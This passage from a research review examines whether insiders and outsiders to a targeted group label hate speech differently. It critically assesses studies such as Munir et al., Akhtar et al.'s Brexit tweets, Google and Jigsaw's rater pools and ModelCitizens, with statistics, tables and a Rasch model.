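The gain was modest, however. If agreement started at 0.40, a proportional rise of 11.3% would bring it to about 0.45, and a rise of 11.3 percentage points would bring it to about 0.51. Insiders and outsiders might still disagree about many posts after reading the same explanation. Some of that disagreement could come from knowledge that doesn't fit in a short note, such as how a stereotype has been used over the years, and some from differences in sensitivity. Insiders also disagree with each other, so perfect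 agreement between the groups is unrealistic.

A note explaining a word in a post can also act as a hint that the post should be flagged, and the annotator may flag it without thinking much about its meaning. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. A stricter test would also attach notes to harmless posts, including some that use the same terms innocently, and check whether outsiders flagged those more often too.

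Knowing a word's definition is sometimes not enough to tell whether a use of it is hateful. Hoeken, Zarriess and Alacam (2024) collected about 4,000 examples of words used in context and had three annotators label each one. They also considered the words' dictionary definitions, which did not always determine whether a use was hateful. Even if a definition identifies a term as a slur, annotators cannot tell from it whether a particular writer means the term as an insult.

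### A conversation about experience before labelling

In an experiment, Munir and colleagues had annotators think about their own lives before labeling posts, but gave them no new information about the posts. The researchers suspected that the usual routine of reading a post, picking a category and moving on gives people little reason to use their own experience.

The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website for online research participants. Each person labelled ten short posts on immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, for a total of 30 posts and 1,040 labels. The posts were synthetic and deliberately ambiguous. Each had to sound like an ordinary opinion, contain no slur or call for harm, and echo arguments that circulate in hostile communities. It also had to be plausible that someone with experience of the targeted group would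 find a different meaning in the post. One immigration post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

Munir and colleagues used a two-by-two design. They recruited half of the annotators for their relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half for their apparent lack of it. Within each half, only some annotators had a guided conversation before labelling.

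Annotators assigned to the conversation first read about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. A language model then asked them up to five questions about how the subject related to their lives. It had instructions to explore seven areas, including class, language, race and disability, without naming them. A model used the answers to write a short first-person account, which annotators could reread while they labelled. The comparison group used the same labelling screen but had no conversation or account, and answered questions about their background only after labelling.

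All annotators rated each post from 1, "not harmful", to 5, "clearly harmful". They also rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post, and explained their answer in at least 50 words. Both halves of the experiment were descriptive because the annotators had no rule to apply.

| Recruited for relevant experience? | Conversation first? | Annotators | Mean harm rating | Mean personal relevance |
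|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 3.16 | 3.51 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 3.08 | 3.19 |
| No | No | 22 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Annotators who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for those who did not (p = .029). They used "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of their labels, compared with 9.5% in the other group. Their average rating of personal relevance was also higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.94 (p = .041). These results are suggestive but not strong, because the study had two main outcomes and neither p-value is below .025, the threshold under a strict correction for testing both.

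Recruiting annotators with relevant experience had less effect. These annotators found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from other annotators' (p = .61). Averaged over all labels, the two groups differed by about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. This is surprising because the researchers had picked posts they expected people with relevant experience to read differently.

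The experiment may have found no significant difference because its coarse recruitment categories mixed people who had relevant knowledge with people who did not. The expected difference was also in how people would interpret the posts, and two people can interpret a post differently and still give it the same harm rating. A p-value of .61 doesn't prove that there was no difference, since an experiment with 104 people could easily miss a small one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that selecting annotators by demographic category alone will give a project noticeably different labels.

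#### Did the annotators agree less?

The researchers also looked at how widely the ratings of each post were spread. They used entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are distributed across the available options:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose a given rating, and the formula adds up the results for all five ratings. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone gives the same rating, 1 bit if annotators split evenly between two ratings, 2 bits if they split evenly between four, and about 2.32 bits, the maximum, if they split evenly between all five.

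The conversation slightly increased disagreement among annotators, which was already wide. Average entropy was 1.88 bits without the conversation, equivalent to an even split between about 3.7 ratings, and 2.05 bits with it, equivalent to an even split between about 4.1 (p = .011). Entropy was higher with the conversation for 20 of the 30 posts.

Entropy ignores the order of the ratings, so a split between 4 and 5 counts the same as a split between 1 and 5. The researchers also calculated a version of Krippendorff's alpha that takes the order into account. Overall, alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066. It fell from 0.103 to 0.001 for the religion posts and from 0.130 to 0.031 for the gender posts, but rose from 0.082 to 0.096 for the immigration posts. The religion and gender results are each based on 12 annotators with the conversation and 12 without, so they are less reliable than the overall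 result.

The immigration posts had 36 annotators with the conversation and only 20 without. Entropy tends to come out too low in small samples because some ratings go unused by chance. By a standard approximation, the difference in group size alone would make entropy for the immigration posts about 0.06 bits higher with the conversation. Averaged over all 30 posts, that is roughly 0.02 of the 0.17-bit rise, so the unequal groups probably don't explain the result. Another weakness is that the researchers used the immigration sessions to finalise how the conversation worked before running the other two topics.

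Munir and colleagues consider lower agreement a success because they wanted to record the range of ways people read a post, whereas it would be a failure in a project where annotators are meant to apply one rule. But more variety is useful only if it reflects how people actually read the posts, and it can also come from confusion or from annotators guessing what the researchers want.

#### Demand effects

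A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is about and adjust their behaviour to suit it. That is a risk here, because someone who has just discussed belonging and discrimination with an interviewer may assume that the researchers hope she will notice harm. The comparison group got no such cue, because their introduction did not mention lived experience.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a demand effect could explain the higher harm ratings. Their main evidence against it is that entropy also rose. They reason that a push towards one answer would have made annotators agree more. This argument holds only if the push affects everyone about equally. Suppose ten annotators would all have rated a post 2, but the conversation leads five of them to rate it 4 because they think the researchers want that. Entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though none of them has noticed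 anything new in the post.

The posts that dealt only with gender are better evidence. Their average harm rating barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the entropy of the ratings rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, more than for any other kind of post. Some annotators therefore found these posts more harmful after the conversation while others found them less harmful, which is hard to explain if annotators generally reported harm to please the researchers. But ratings of the posts that dealt only with religion rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in their spread, as we would expect if everyone had responded to the same cue. There were only six posts of each kind, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

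Annotators' answers about whom the posts targeted are another way to check whether they had found hidden meanings. They said a post targeted no one in 9.3% of cases with the conversation and 15.0% without it, but this difference is not statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each person having labelled ten posts (p = .38).

#### What the annotators drew on

The written explanations suggest that the conversation did not give outsiders the knowledge that insiders have. Munir and colleagues analysed 240 explanations from 24 of the annotators. Among people not recruited for relevant experience, the share of explanations that mentioned an aspect of the writer's own life rose from 10.0% to 48.3% with the conversation. These people often mentioned a different aspect from the one the researchers had recruited for. For posts about gender, for example, some men referred to class or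 the region where they grew up.

So outsiders who gave higher harm ratings after the conversation had not necessarily come closer to seeing what the targets saw. They may have reached similar ratings for unrelated reasons. A few annotators instead gave a post a lower rating because they had never come across the hostile meaning it might have. An insider could see this as the kind of ignorance that makes outsiders unreliable.

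Annotators also did not become more tentative as they disagreed more. About 71% of explanations after the conversation committed to a single reading of the post, compared with 64% without the conversation. Annotators drew more on their own experience and remained just as sure of their answers, which is a reason to be careful about treating a confident appeal to experience as evidence that a label is right.

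The language model's part in the conversation raises further doubts. When the researchers checked 12 of the first-person accounts against the conversations behind them, five contained at least one detail that the person's words did not support. Two of the 12 annotators ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. In 44% of the explanations written after a conversation, the coders found no link to the account, and these explanations drew on the writer's own position about as rarely as those from the comparison group.

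Munir and colleagues regard their effects as an upper limit on what a general collection of posts would show, because their posts were synthetic and chosen to be ambiguous. Personal experience has less room to change how someone reads an open threat. The synthetic posts also had no author, thread or history, which real annotators could sometimes use to work out what an ambiguous remark means. The experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels against, so it cannot show whether the conversation improved them. The researchers also warn that a method that reliably changes harm ratings could be used to produce the labels someone wants.

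### Reflecting on each judgement

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked annotators to reflect on their backgrounds both before and while making a judgement, which they call reflexive annotating. Their 30 crowd workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products, so the study is only indirectly relevant to hate speech. The workers highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained why. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards.

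The results support the idea that it is hard to tell from a demographic form which experience someone is using. One Black woman referred to her gender when she criticised the job advertisement, and to her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. Even the tags that workers chose for their own comments could be misleading. Another woman explained that expensive products exclude people on low incomes, but tagged her comment only with gender.

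Some workers became more aware of what they might be missing. One first called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude people who spoke the language fluently. But she may have noticed this because she reread the text, not because she had thought about her identity. Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that reread the texts without the reflection exercise, so their study is better evidence of how people explain their judgements than of what changes them.

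Reflection also had drawbacks. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts. In the interviews, one man said that remembering his childhood could be emotional, and a white woman described feeling guilty about her advantages. Other workers wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a choice to hold back. Anyone who relied on such explanations would therefore learn most from the workers most willing to tell strangers personal things, and those workers may not be typical of their groups.

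### Crossing identity with instructions

None of these experiments asked some insiders and some outsiders for their own judgement and gave the rest of each group a written rule. Röttger and colleagues varied the instructions but did not compare insiders with outsiders. Munir and colleagues compared people with and without relevant experience, but asked all of them for their own judgement. The study of background information compared insiders with outsiders, but varied their knowledge of the terms rather than the instructions. We can therefore only infer how far a good rulebook reduces the importance of group membership.

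An experiment to measure this would need four groups: insiders using their own judgement, outsiders using theirs, insiders with full guidelines, and outsiders with full guidelines. Suppose that insiders using their own judgement flag 40 posts in 100 and outsiders flag 28, while with guidelines insiders flag 33 and outsiders 31. The guidelines have then reduced the gap from 12 posts to two. Estimating that reduction of ten posts takes about four times as many annotators as estimating the average gap between insiders and outsiders with the same precision. Studies with a few dozen people in each group would be unlikely to detect the effect unless it was large.

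The choice of posts would matter as much as the number of annotators. The groups would probably label open insults in much the same way, whatever their instructions. The experiment would also need coded insults, reclaimed slurs and harmless posts in an unfamiliar dialect, because insiders' knowledge should help with these. The guidelines should leave out some of the coded insults, since guideline writers cannot anticipate every phrase that annotators will meet.

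Finally, researchers would have to establish what the posts meant and how the rule applied to them before the labelling began, ideally with help from members of the targeted groups who took no part in the labelling. Otherwise, if the gap between insiders and outsiders shrank, it would be unclear whether the guidelines had helped outsiders recognise what insiders already saw or had led insiders to stop reporting it.

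## Studies that give the same posts to insiders and outsiders

Most of the evidence on group membership comes from a simpler design, in which researchers show the same posts to a panel of insiders and a panel of outsiders, give both the same instructions, and compare the labels. If the labels differ, the researchers still need to know whether two panels from the same group would have differed just as much, and whether either panel was right.

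### Early comparisons

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared how feminist and anti-racist activists and crowd workers labelled tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The dataset contains 6,909 tweets. In *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021), Akhtar, Basile and Patti explain that the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and that the crowd workers saw only tweets the activists had labelled. According to Goyal and colleagues, the crowd workers were more likely than the activists to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist.

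This comparison cannot isolate the effect of group membership, because the activists differed from the crowd workers in expertise and political commitment, and only perhaps in identity. An anti-racist activist may be white, and a crowd worker may be a Black woman. The word "mislabel" is also accurate only if the activists were right. Goyal and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, citing a finding by Davidson and others that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white users.

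Akhtar and colleagues chose their own annotators by background. They collected tweets about Brexit from the week around the 2016 referendum, filtered them with search terms such as "immigrant", "Muslim" and several slurs, and drew 1,120 at random. Six volunteers labelled every tweet. Three were students of Muslim background who were first- or second-generation immigrants, and the other three were researchers with Western backgrounds. Both groups had the same training and written guidelines.

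Annotators agreed much more within the groups than across them. For hate speech, kappa was 0.52 to 0.66 for pairs of insiders and 0.41 to 0.45 for pairs of outsiders, but only 0.20 to 0.28 for an insider paired with an outsider. On 62 tweets, all three insiders said "hateful" and all three outsiders disagreed; the reverse never happened. All six annotators agreed on "hateful" for only 13 tweets.

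At least some of this gap is hard to explain by outsiders' ignorance. One of the 62 tweets described a refugee as a raping, murdering savage, which anyone can understand without special vocabulary. The insiders may have been more sensitive to it, or the two groups may have read the guidelines differently. The closest case in the other direction was a tweet calling for the deportation of Anna Soubry, a British member of parliament. Two of the three outsiders marked it hateful, but none of the insiders did.

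The result is more interesting because both groups had the same guidelines, and written rules should narrow a gap caused by differences in sensitivity. But these guidelines evidently left a lot to judgement, since the three outsiders, who had annotated text before, reached a kappa of only 0.43 among themselves. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with full guidelines reached 0.78.

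To check that background was what divided the annotators, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each tweet:

polarisation = average agreement within the two groups × (1 − agreement among all six annotators)

Agreement here is 1 when everyone gives the same label and 0 when the labels split evenly, so the polarisation index reaches 1 only when each group is unanimous and the two groups disagree. For hate speech, the index averaged 0.14 when annotators were grouped by background, and at most 0.09 with any other grouping.

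That result could be due to chance. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if background had nothing to do with the labels, the real grouping would come out on top one time in ten. Only more annotators, not more tweets, would lower that chance. The groups also differed in more than background. *Change My Mind* (Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto, 2022) describes the outsiders as PhD students, and their training in linguistic annotation could have made them more reluctant to flag a tweet.

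The annotators also marked whether each tweet contained a stereotype, but on this question the division by background did not hold. One outsider agreed with each of the insiders (kappa 0.41 to 0.43) more than the insiders agreed with each other (0.30 to 0.36). Overall agreement was 0.29, the lowest of the four labels in the study. Cercas Curry and colleagues hoped that asking about stereotypes would make labelling less subjective, but these six annotators agreed less about stereotypes than about hate.

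Larimore and others (2021) compared white and non-white annotators on a fairly small set of tweets. Goyal and colleagues report that the two groups rated tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics or empowering history. This comparison is rougher than one between insiders and outsiders because an Asian American annotator, for example, counts as non-white but is an outsider to a post about Black people.

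### Google and Jigsaw's rater pools

Goyal and colleagues at Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw ran a much larger comparison, using 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news articles. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. To limit how much abuse annotators had to read, the researchers kept comments that Perspective API scored as likely to be toxic to at most 30% of the sample.

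A contractor recruited three pools of annotators in the United States, all aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the third, the control pool, as neither. Five people from each pool rated the toxicity of every comment, giving 382,500 ratings in total. The scale ran from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"), with 0 for "unsure". The instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. Annotators also marked identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

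Everyone first had to score at least 75% on a 50-question test, and the contractor chose the people with the highest scores. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test so that annotators would not learn a "right" answer to them. But the test still selected people who shared the researchers' general idea of toxicity, so the annotator pools were probably more alike than the populations they came from.

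#### Odds ratios

The study reports its main comparison in odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 here means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control pool compared with LGBTQ pool | Control pool compared with African American pool |
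|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

These differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool rated 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool rated 19.3% toxic. For identity attack, the label closest to hate speech, a rate of 10% in the LGBTQ pool would correspond to 9.1% in the control pool. The differences for threats look larger as ratios, but threats are rare. If the African American pool saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%.

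The African American pool was less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult, and was not detectably more likely to call it toxic. This pattern doesn't suggest that insiders are more sensitive to everything.

However, the ratios may understate the effect of being an insider because they average over all 25,500 comments. Most of the African American pool were outsiders to the comments about LGBTQ people, and no pool counted as insiders for the comments that mentioned neither group. A large difference on comments about the annotators' own group could shrink to a few per cent in the average.

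The p-values also call for some caution. The test has only three degrees of freedom, so the model cannot have estimated a separate effect for each annotator or comment. If a few unusually strict people rated thousands of comments each, they could shift the results for a whole pool, and a model that treats every rating as independent would produce p-values that are too small.

#### Disagreement in both directions

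Two pools' ratings can be nearly equal on average even when they differ widely on individual comments. Goyal and colleagues therefore counted the comments on which two pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point. The African American and control pools differed that much on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. For identity attack ratings, which used a three-point scale, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

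The disagreements went in both directions about equally often. When they were large, the control pool was somewhat more likely to find the comment toxic, by a ratio of about eight to five compared with the African American pool and five to four compared with the LGBTQ pool.

Outsiders seem to have misunderstood some of the examples. All five control annotators, but none of the African American annotators, gave a toxic rating to a sarcastic remark that a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. Four of five control annotators, but no LGBTQ annotators, also rated "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic. In both cases, the outsiders seem to have reacted to the mention of a group and missed that the writer supported that group.

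The control annotators did not flag some other comments. One pointed out that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and his victims white, and added that its writer was just saying. No control annotator found it toxic, but all five African American annotators did. The argument from knowledge predicts differences in both directions.

The researchers chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences for their clear connection to identity, so they don't show what a typical disagreement looks like. Yet one of them was a rant about a parasite that makes women who own cats kill themselves. All the LGBTQ annotators and none of the control annotators found it toxic, but it is not obvious why being LGBTQ would help anyone judge it.

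Of the comments with large disagreement, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which two pools had exactly the same average rating. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using insiders on comments about identity. But 67% of all comments in the collection mentioned an identity, so 71% is only slightly above the overall rate. The contrast comes mainly from the low figure for exact agreement. Pools are most likely to have exactly the same average rating when everybody finds a comment harmless, which is more likely for remarks about road repairs than for remarks about race.

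#### Models trained on each pool

The researchers also trained a copy of the language model BERT on each pool's ratings and tested the three classifiers on three collections of texts. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Civil Comments | HateCheck | Synthetic sentences |
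|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 0.903 | 0.746 | 0.973 |
| African American model | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.972 |
| LGBTQ model | 0.869 | 0.792 | 0.987 |
| Perspective API | 0.974 | 0.664 | 0.994 |

Neither insider model was better on every test set. The LGBTQ model beat the control model on the synthetic sentences and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, but came last on Civil Comments. The African American model did the reverse. Perspective came last on HateCheck despite having far more training data than the other models.

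Insiders' ratings showed a clearer advantage in a narrower test. It mixed harmless comments that contained a term such as "gay" with toxic comments that did not, and checked whether the classifier ranked the toxic ones higher. Classifiers that treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity do badly on this test. The LGBTQ model did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American model improved on "muslim" but did worse on "gay" and "queer", so one minority group's ratings did not consistently make the classifier fairer to another.

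Goyal and colleagues object that general annotators, rather than specialised pools, had labelled the test collections and so in effect decided which classifier counted as best.

### ModelCitizens

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched annotators to posts more closely than Google had. The posts are about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three insiders and three outsiders labelled each post. In total, 828 people in the United States took part through Prolific.

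All 6,822 posts were machine-generated rather than taken from social media. Of these, 2,520 are statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated text about minorities. The other 4,302 place those statements in Reddit-style conversations. GPT-4o wrote one hostile and one harmless conversation around each statement, and the researchers kept only conversations that insiders considered realistic.

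Annotators rated each post from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic. The insiders' and outsiders' labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the insiders found a post toxic and "amplified harm" when only the outsiders did.

Amplified harm was more common overall, and clearly so for posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were roughly balanced. Posts about Asian people were the only ones where outsiders more often missed harm that insiders reported. The researchers suggest that outsiders overestimate the harm to some groups because Americans have become more alert to prejudice against those groups than against others.

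This is nearly the opposite of the result for the Brexit tweets, where the insiders reported all of the extra hate. One likely reason is that Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators how toxic, offensive or harmful a comment was "to the lgbtq+ community", or whichever group the post was about. A straight annotator could find a comment harmless and still give it a 5 because he expected it to hurt gay people. The study therefore measures how well outsiders predict a group's reaction, and their predictions tended to be too high. It gives little evidence about whether outsiders are less sensitive themselves.

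Insiders, like outsiders, were answering a question about other people, although they had more to base their answers on. A lesbian who wasn't bothered by a comment might still think it harmful to the community. The insiders also weren't representative of their groups. For example, 90% of the Jewish annotators were men.

Adding a conversation around a statement reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that outsiders only lack information, because while a note on vocabulary explains a post, a conversation can change what the statement means and gives annotators more text to interpret differently.

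### Two panels from the same group

Any two small panels will disagree sometimes, even if everyone in them comes from the same group. To know how much of the difference between insiders and outsiders comes from group membership, researchers need to compare it with how often two random halves of one group would differ.

We can roughly estimate how often two panels would differ by chance on Google's comments. Suppose that everyone, in every pool, has a 40% chance of rating a certain comment "toxic" and otherwise rates it "not toxic". Two panels of five will then differ by a full point or more about 10% of the time. This falls to about 4% if the chance is 20%, and to zero if nobody would rate the comment "toxic". The observed figure of about 12% covers both contested and bland comments, so chance probably doesn't account for all of it, but it could easily account for a large part.

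Chance can also produce striking examples. If a comment divides people evenly, one panel of five will unanimously call it toxic and the other will unanimously call it harmless about once in 500 times. If 5,000 of the 25,500 comments were like this, we would expect about ten complete reversals even with no difference between the pools. Goyal and colleagues published the individual ratings, so anyone can check how much of the disagreement is due to chance by shuffling each comment's 15 ratings, dealing them into three new panels of five, and counting the large disagreements again.

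ModelCitizens had even smaller panels, so its baseline disagreement should be higher. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. If 40% of individual labels are "toxic", and the share of people who object to a post varies across posts according to a beta distribution that matches these alphas, two panels of three people from the same population would reach different majority labels on about 26% of posts at an alpha of 0.30 and about 18% at 0.47.

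Compared with that baseline, 27.5% is not very high. The baseline is a crude estimate and probably a little high, because the reported alphas seem to include disagreement between insiders and outsiders. Even so, most of the disagreement in ModelCitizens could be disagreement that would also arise between two panels of insiders.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group difference than their number. Two random halves of one group should disagree about equally often in each direction. Chance therefore cannot easily explain why outsiders consistently saw more harm than insiders in posts about women and less in posts about Asian people, or why all 62 Brexit tweets that fully divided the two groups did so in the same direction. But each Brexit group had only three people, so their personalities might explain the split rather than their backgrounds.

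Balanced disagreement, as in Google's study, is harder to interpret. It could arise by chance, or because insiders recognise coded insults and also understand in-group jokes. A researcher could tell these apart by having a second panel from each group rate the same comments. Insults that only insiders recognise would divide the new panels too, while most chance disagreements wouldn't recur.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Is psychology getting race wrong?* that Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, asked Black, Latino and white Americans to rate the same anti-immigrant tweets three times. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all" racist) to 9 ("extremely"). Martinez dropped people whose ratings were inconsistent, which left 306. The repeated ratings let him separate stable differences of opinion from carelessness, which a study with one rating per person cannot do.

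White participants gave lower ratings on average than Black or Latino participants. But people disagreed as much within each racial group as across the whole sample, and a second study with 301 people found the same. Participants tended to agree that tweets with more aggressive language were more racist. Their disagreements had more to do with their politics, how much they favoured social hierarchy, and whether they blamed racial inequality on lack of effort.

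The groups' ratings differ on average, even though people within each group disagree. Replacing a large white panel with a large Black or Latino one would therefore raise the ratings somewhat, but replacing one annotator with another could raise or lower them. These group comparisons are not strictly between insiders and outsiders, though, because the tweets were about a border wall and a ban on travel from mainly Muslim countries, and a Black American is not necessarily a target of either.

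### Whether the insiders are right

Even if a difference between insiders and outsiders holds up with new panels, that doesn't show that the insiders' labels are correct. The terms "missed harm" and "amplified harm" are accurate only if they are. If the researchers had treated the outsiders' labels as correct, the same data would show insiders missing harm to women and exaggerating harm to Asian people.

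The assumption matters most in Suvarna and colleagues' classifier tests. They used the insiders' labels as gold labels and trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, on different sets of labels from the same collection. They then measured how often each copy matched the insiders' labels on 669 held-out posts.

| Labels used for training | Match with insiders' labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
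| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Insiders and outsiders combined | 74.9% |
| Insiders | 75.2% |

The researchers suggest that insiders may provide a more reliable signal of toxicity. But the comparison doesn't show that insiders' labels are more accurate, because the models were tested against insiders' labels. A model trained on insiders' labels should predict those labels better whether or not they are right. The model trained on outsiders' labels would have had the same advantage if the test had used outsiders' labels.

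Insiders' labels helped surprisingly little, even on a test that favours them. The model trained on insiders' labels classified about two more of the 669 posts correctly than the one trained on the combined labels, and about 19 more than the one trained on outsiders' labels. Each model's score has a margin of error of a little over three percentage points, so the 19-post gap is suggestive at most. Training on outsiders' labels alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement over the original model, so most of what the models learned must have been common to both groups.

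The insider-trained model, LlamaCitizen-8B, also beat the existing systems tested. The best of these, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched insiders on 69.7% of posts, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 58.6% for Perspective API. None of these systems was given the training posts or their labels. LlamaCitizen-8B's score of 75.2% is better than it sounds, because by the rough estimate above, a second panel of three insiders would match the first on only about 74% to 82% of posts.

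One way to avoid this circularity is to test the models on labels from other sources. LlamaCitizen-8B did better than the original Llama on three other collections, including HateModerate, which tests whether a model follows Facebook's content policies. On HateModerate, training raised the model's F1, a score that balances missed posts against false alarms, from 74.3 to 76.0. The training was therefore useful beyond its own collection, but the researchers did not test the outsider-trained model on these collections, so it is unclear whether it mattered who supplied the labels.

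If the goal is to predict what insiders think, their answers are the right standard, so circularity is not a problem. The remaining problems are practical. Three people are a small sample of any group, and different insiders should label the training and test data. Suvarna and colleagues split their data by post, not by annotator, so a model could have learned the habits of particular people who labelled both the training and test posts.

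There can also be reasons other than accuracy for preferring insiders' labels. Akhtar and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group's labels for the Brexit tweets. They make the argument from standing when they suggest that a developer might choose the classifier trained on the targets' labels in order to "give voice" to them.

They also propose an "inclusive" classifier, which flags a post if either group's classifier would. This is reasonable if annotators' only mistake is overlooking hate. It would have changed little on the Brexit tweets, since the insiders flagged almost everything the outsiders did. On posts about women or LGBTQ+ people in ModelCitizens, it would remove many posts that insiders consider harmless but that offended outsiders on their behalf.

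A project that applies a written rule needs someone to examine the disputed posts. The 62 disputed Brexit tweets would be a good place to start, since both groups used the same guidelines. A reviewer could check, for example, whether the guidelines cover an insult to a single refugee. If they clearly do, the outsiders were wrong about the tweet that called a refugee a savage. If the guidelines don't specify this, neither group made a mistake, and the guidelines need another sentence to cover such cases.

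Researchers can also measure knowledge separately from labels. *The Marley Hypothesis* surveyed white students at a university in the American Midwest and Black students at two historically Black universities. The white students perceived less racism, both in particular incidents and in society. They were also worse at distinguishing true statements about past racism from invented ones, and this gap in knowledge statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in perception.

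The history test had correct answers, so the researchers could show that the Black students knew more without assuming that their perceptions were right. The result fits Matsuda's account of the Seattle managers who had probably never heard of Vincent Chin. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge caused the perceptions, since students who already take racism seriously may learn more about its history. It also doesn't show who was right about any particular incident.

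Researchers could run a similar test for annotation by quizzing both panels on the phrases and events that the posts refer to. If outsiders who did well on the quiz labelled posts much as insiders did, a project could recruit annotators for what they know. If insiders and outsiders with the same scores still labelled posts differently, the difference would have to come from something else, such as sensitivity, or knowledge that the quiz didn't cover.

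## Statistical analyses of large labelled collections

Researchers can also compare insiders and outsiders without recruiting special panels, by searching existing collections for posts that both have labelled. The collection must record who labelled each post and whom the post was about. The survey by Wang and colleagues showed that most collections don't even record who labelled each post.

### The Measuring Hate Speech collection

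Most of the analyses below use Measuring Hate Speech, a public collection that Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They gathered comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each annotator received 26 comments and answered ten questions about each, on topics such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. One question asked whether the comment was hate speech and gave a one-sentence definition. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given a short definition still relied mostly on their own views, so these labels probably reflect the annotators' opinions more than the definition.

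Annotators also marked which groups each comment was about, and could give their own race, gender, religion, sexuality, age, education, income and politics. Researchers can therefore select, for example, comments about Black people that both Black and white annotators labelled.

The project began with 11,143 annotators and 50,070 comments. Quality checks reduced this to 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments, with about 136,000 sets of labels (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* gives 7,912 annotators for the same number of label sets.

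Some of those checks may have affected the comparison between insiders and outsiders. The researchers dropped people who too often missed the target group in comments known to have one. Many of them were probably careless, but an outsider who doesn't recognise a coded reference would make the same mistake. The researchers also dropped people whose answers were too erratic given everyone else's. An insider who flags coded insults and accepts reclaimed slurs could look erratic, although the limit was loose enough that a few such answers would probably not have excluded her.

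The collection is large, but it includes very few annotators from some of the targeted groups. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) reports 791 Black annotators and 56 Muslim ones. If both groups saw the usual mix of comments, Black annotators supplied more than 2,000 labels on comments about Black people, and Muslim annotators fewer than 100 on comments about Muslims.

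### Separating the comment from the annotator

If one annotator calls a comment hateful and another does not, the second may simply be harder to convince. Item response models, which come from educational testing, separate such differences between people from differences between the things they rate. Kennedy and colleagues used a type called the many-facet Rasch model:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

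Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment
- δ, the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "does this call for genocide?" than for "is this insulting?"
- α, the severity of the annotator
- τₖ, the difficulty of moving up from answer k−1 to answer k

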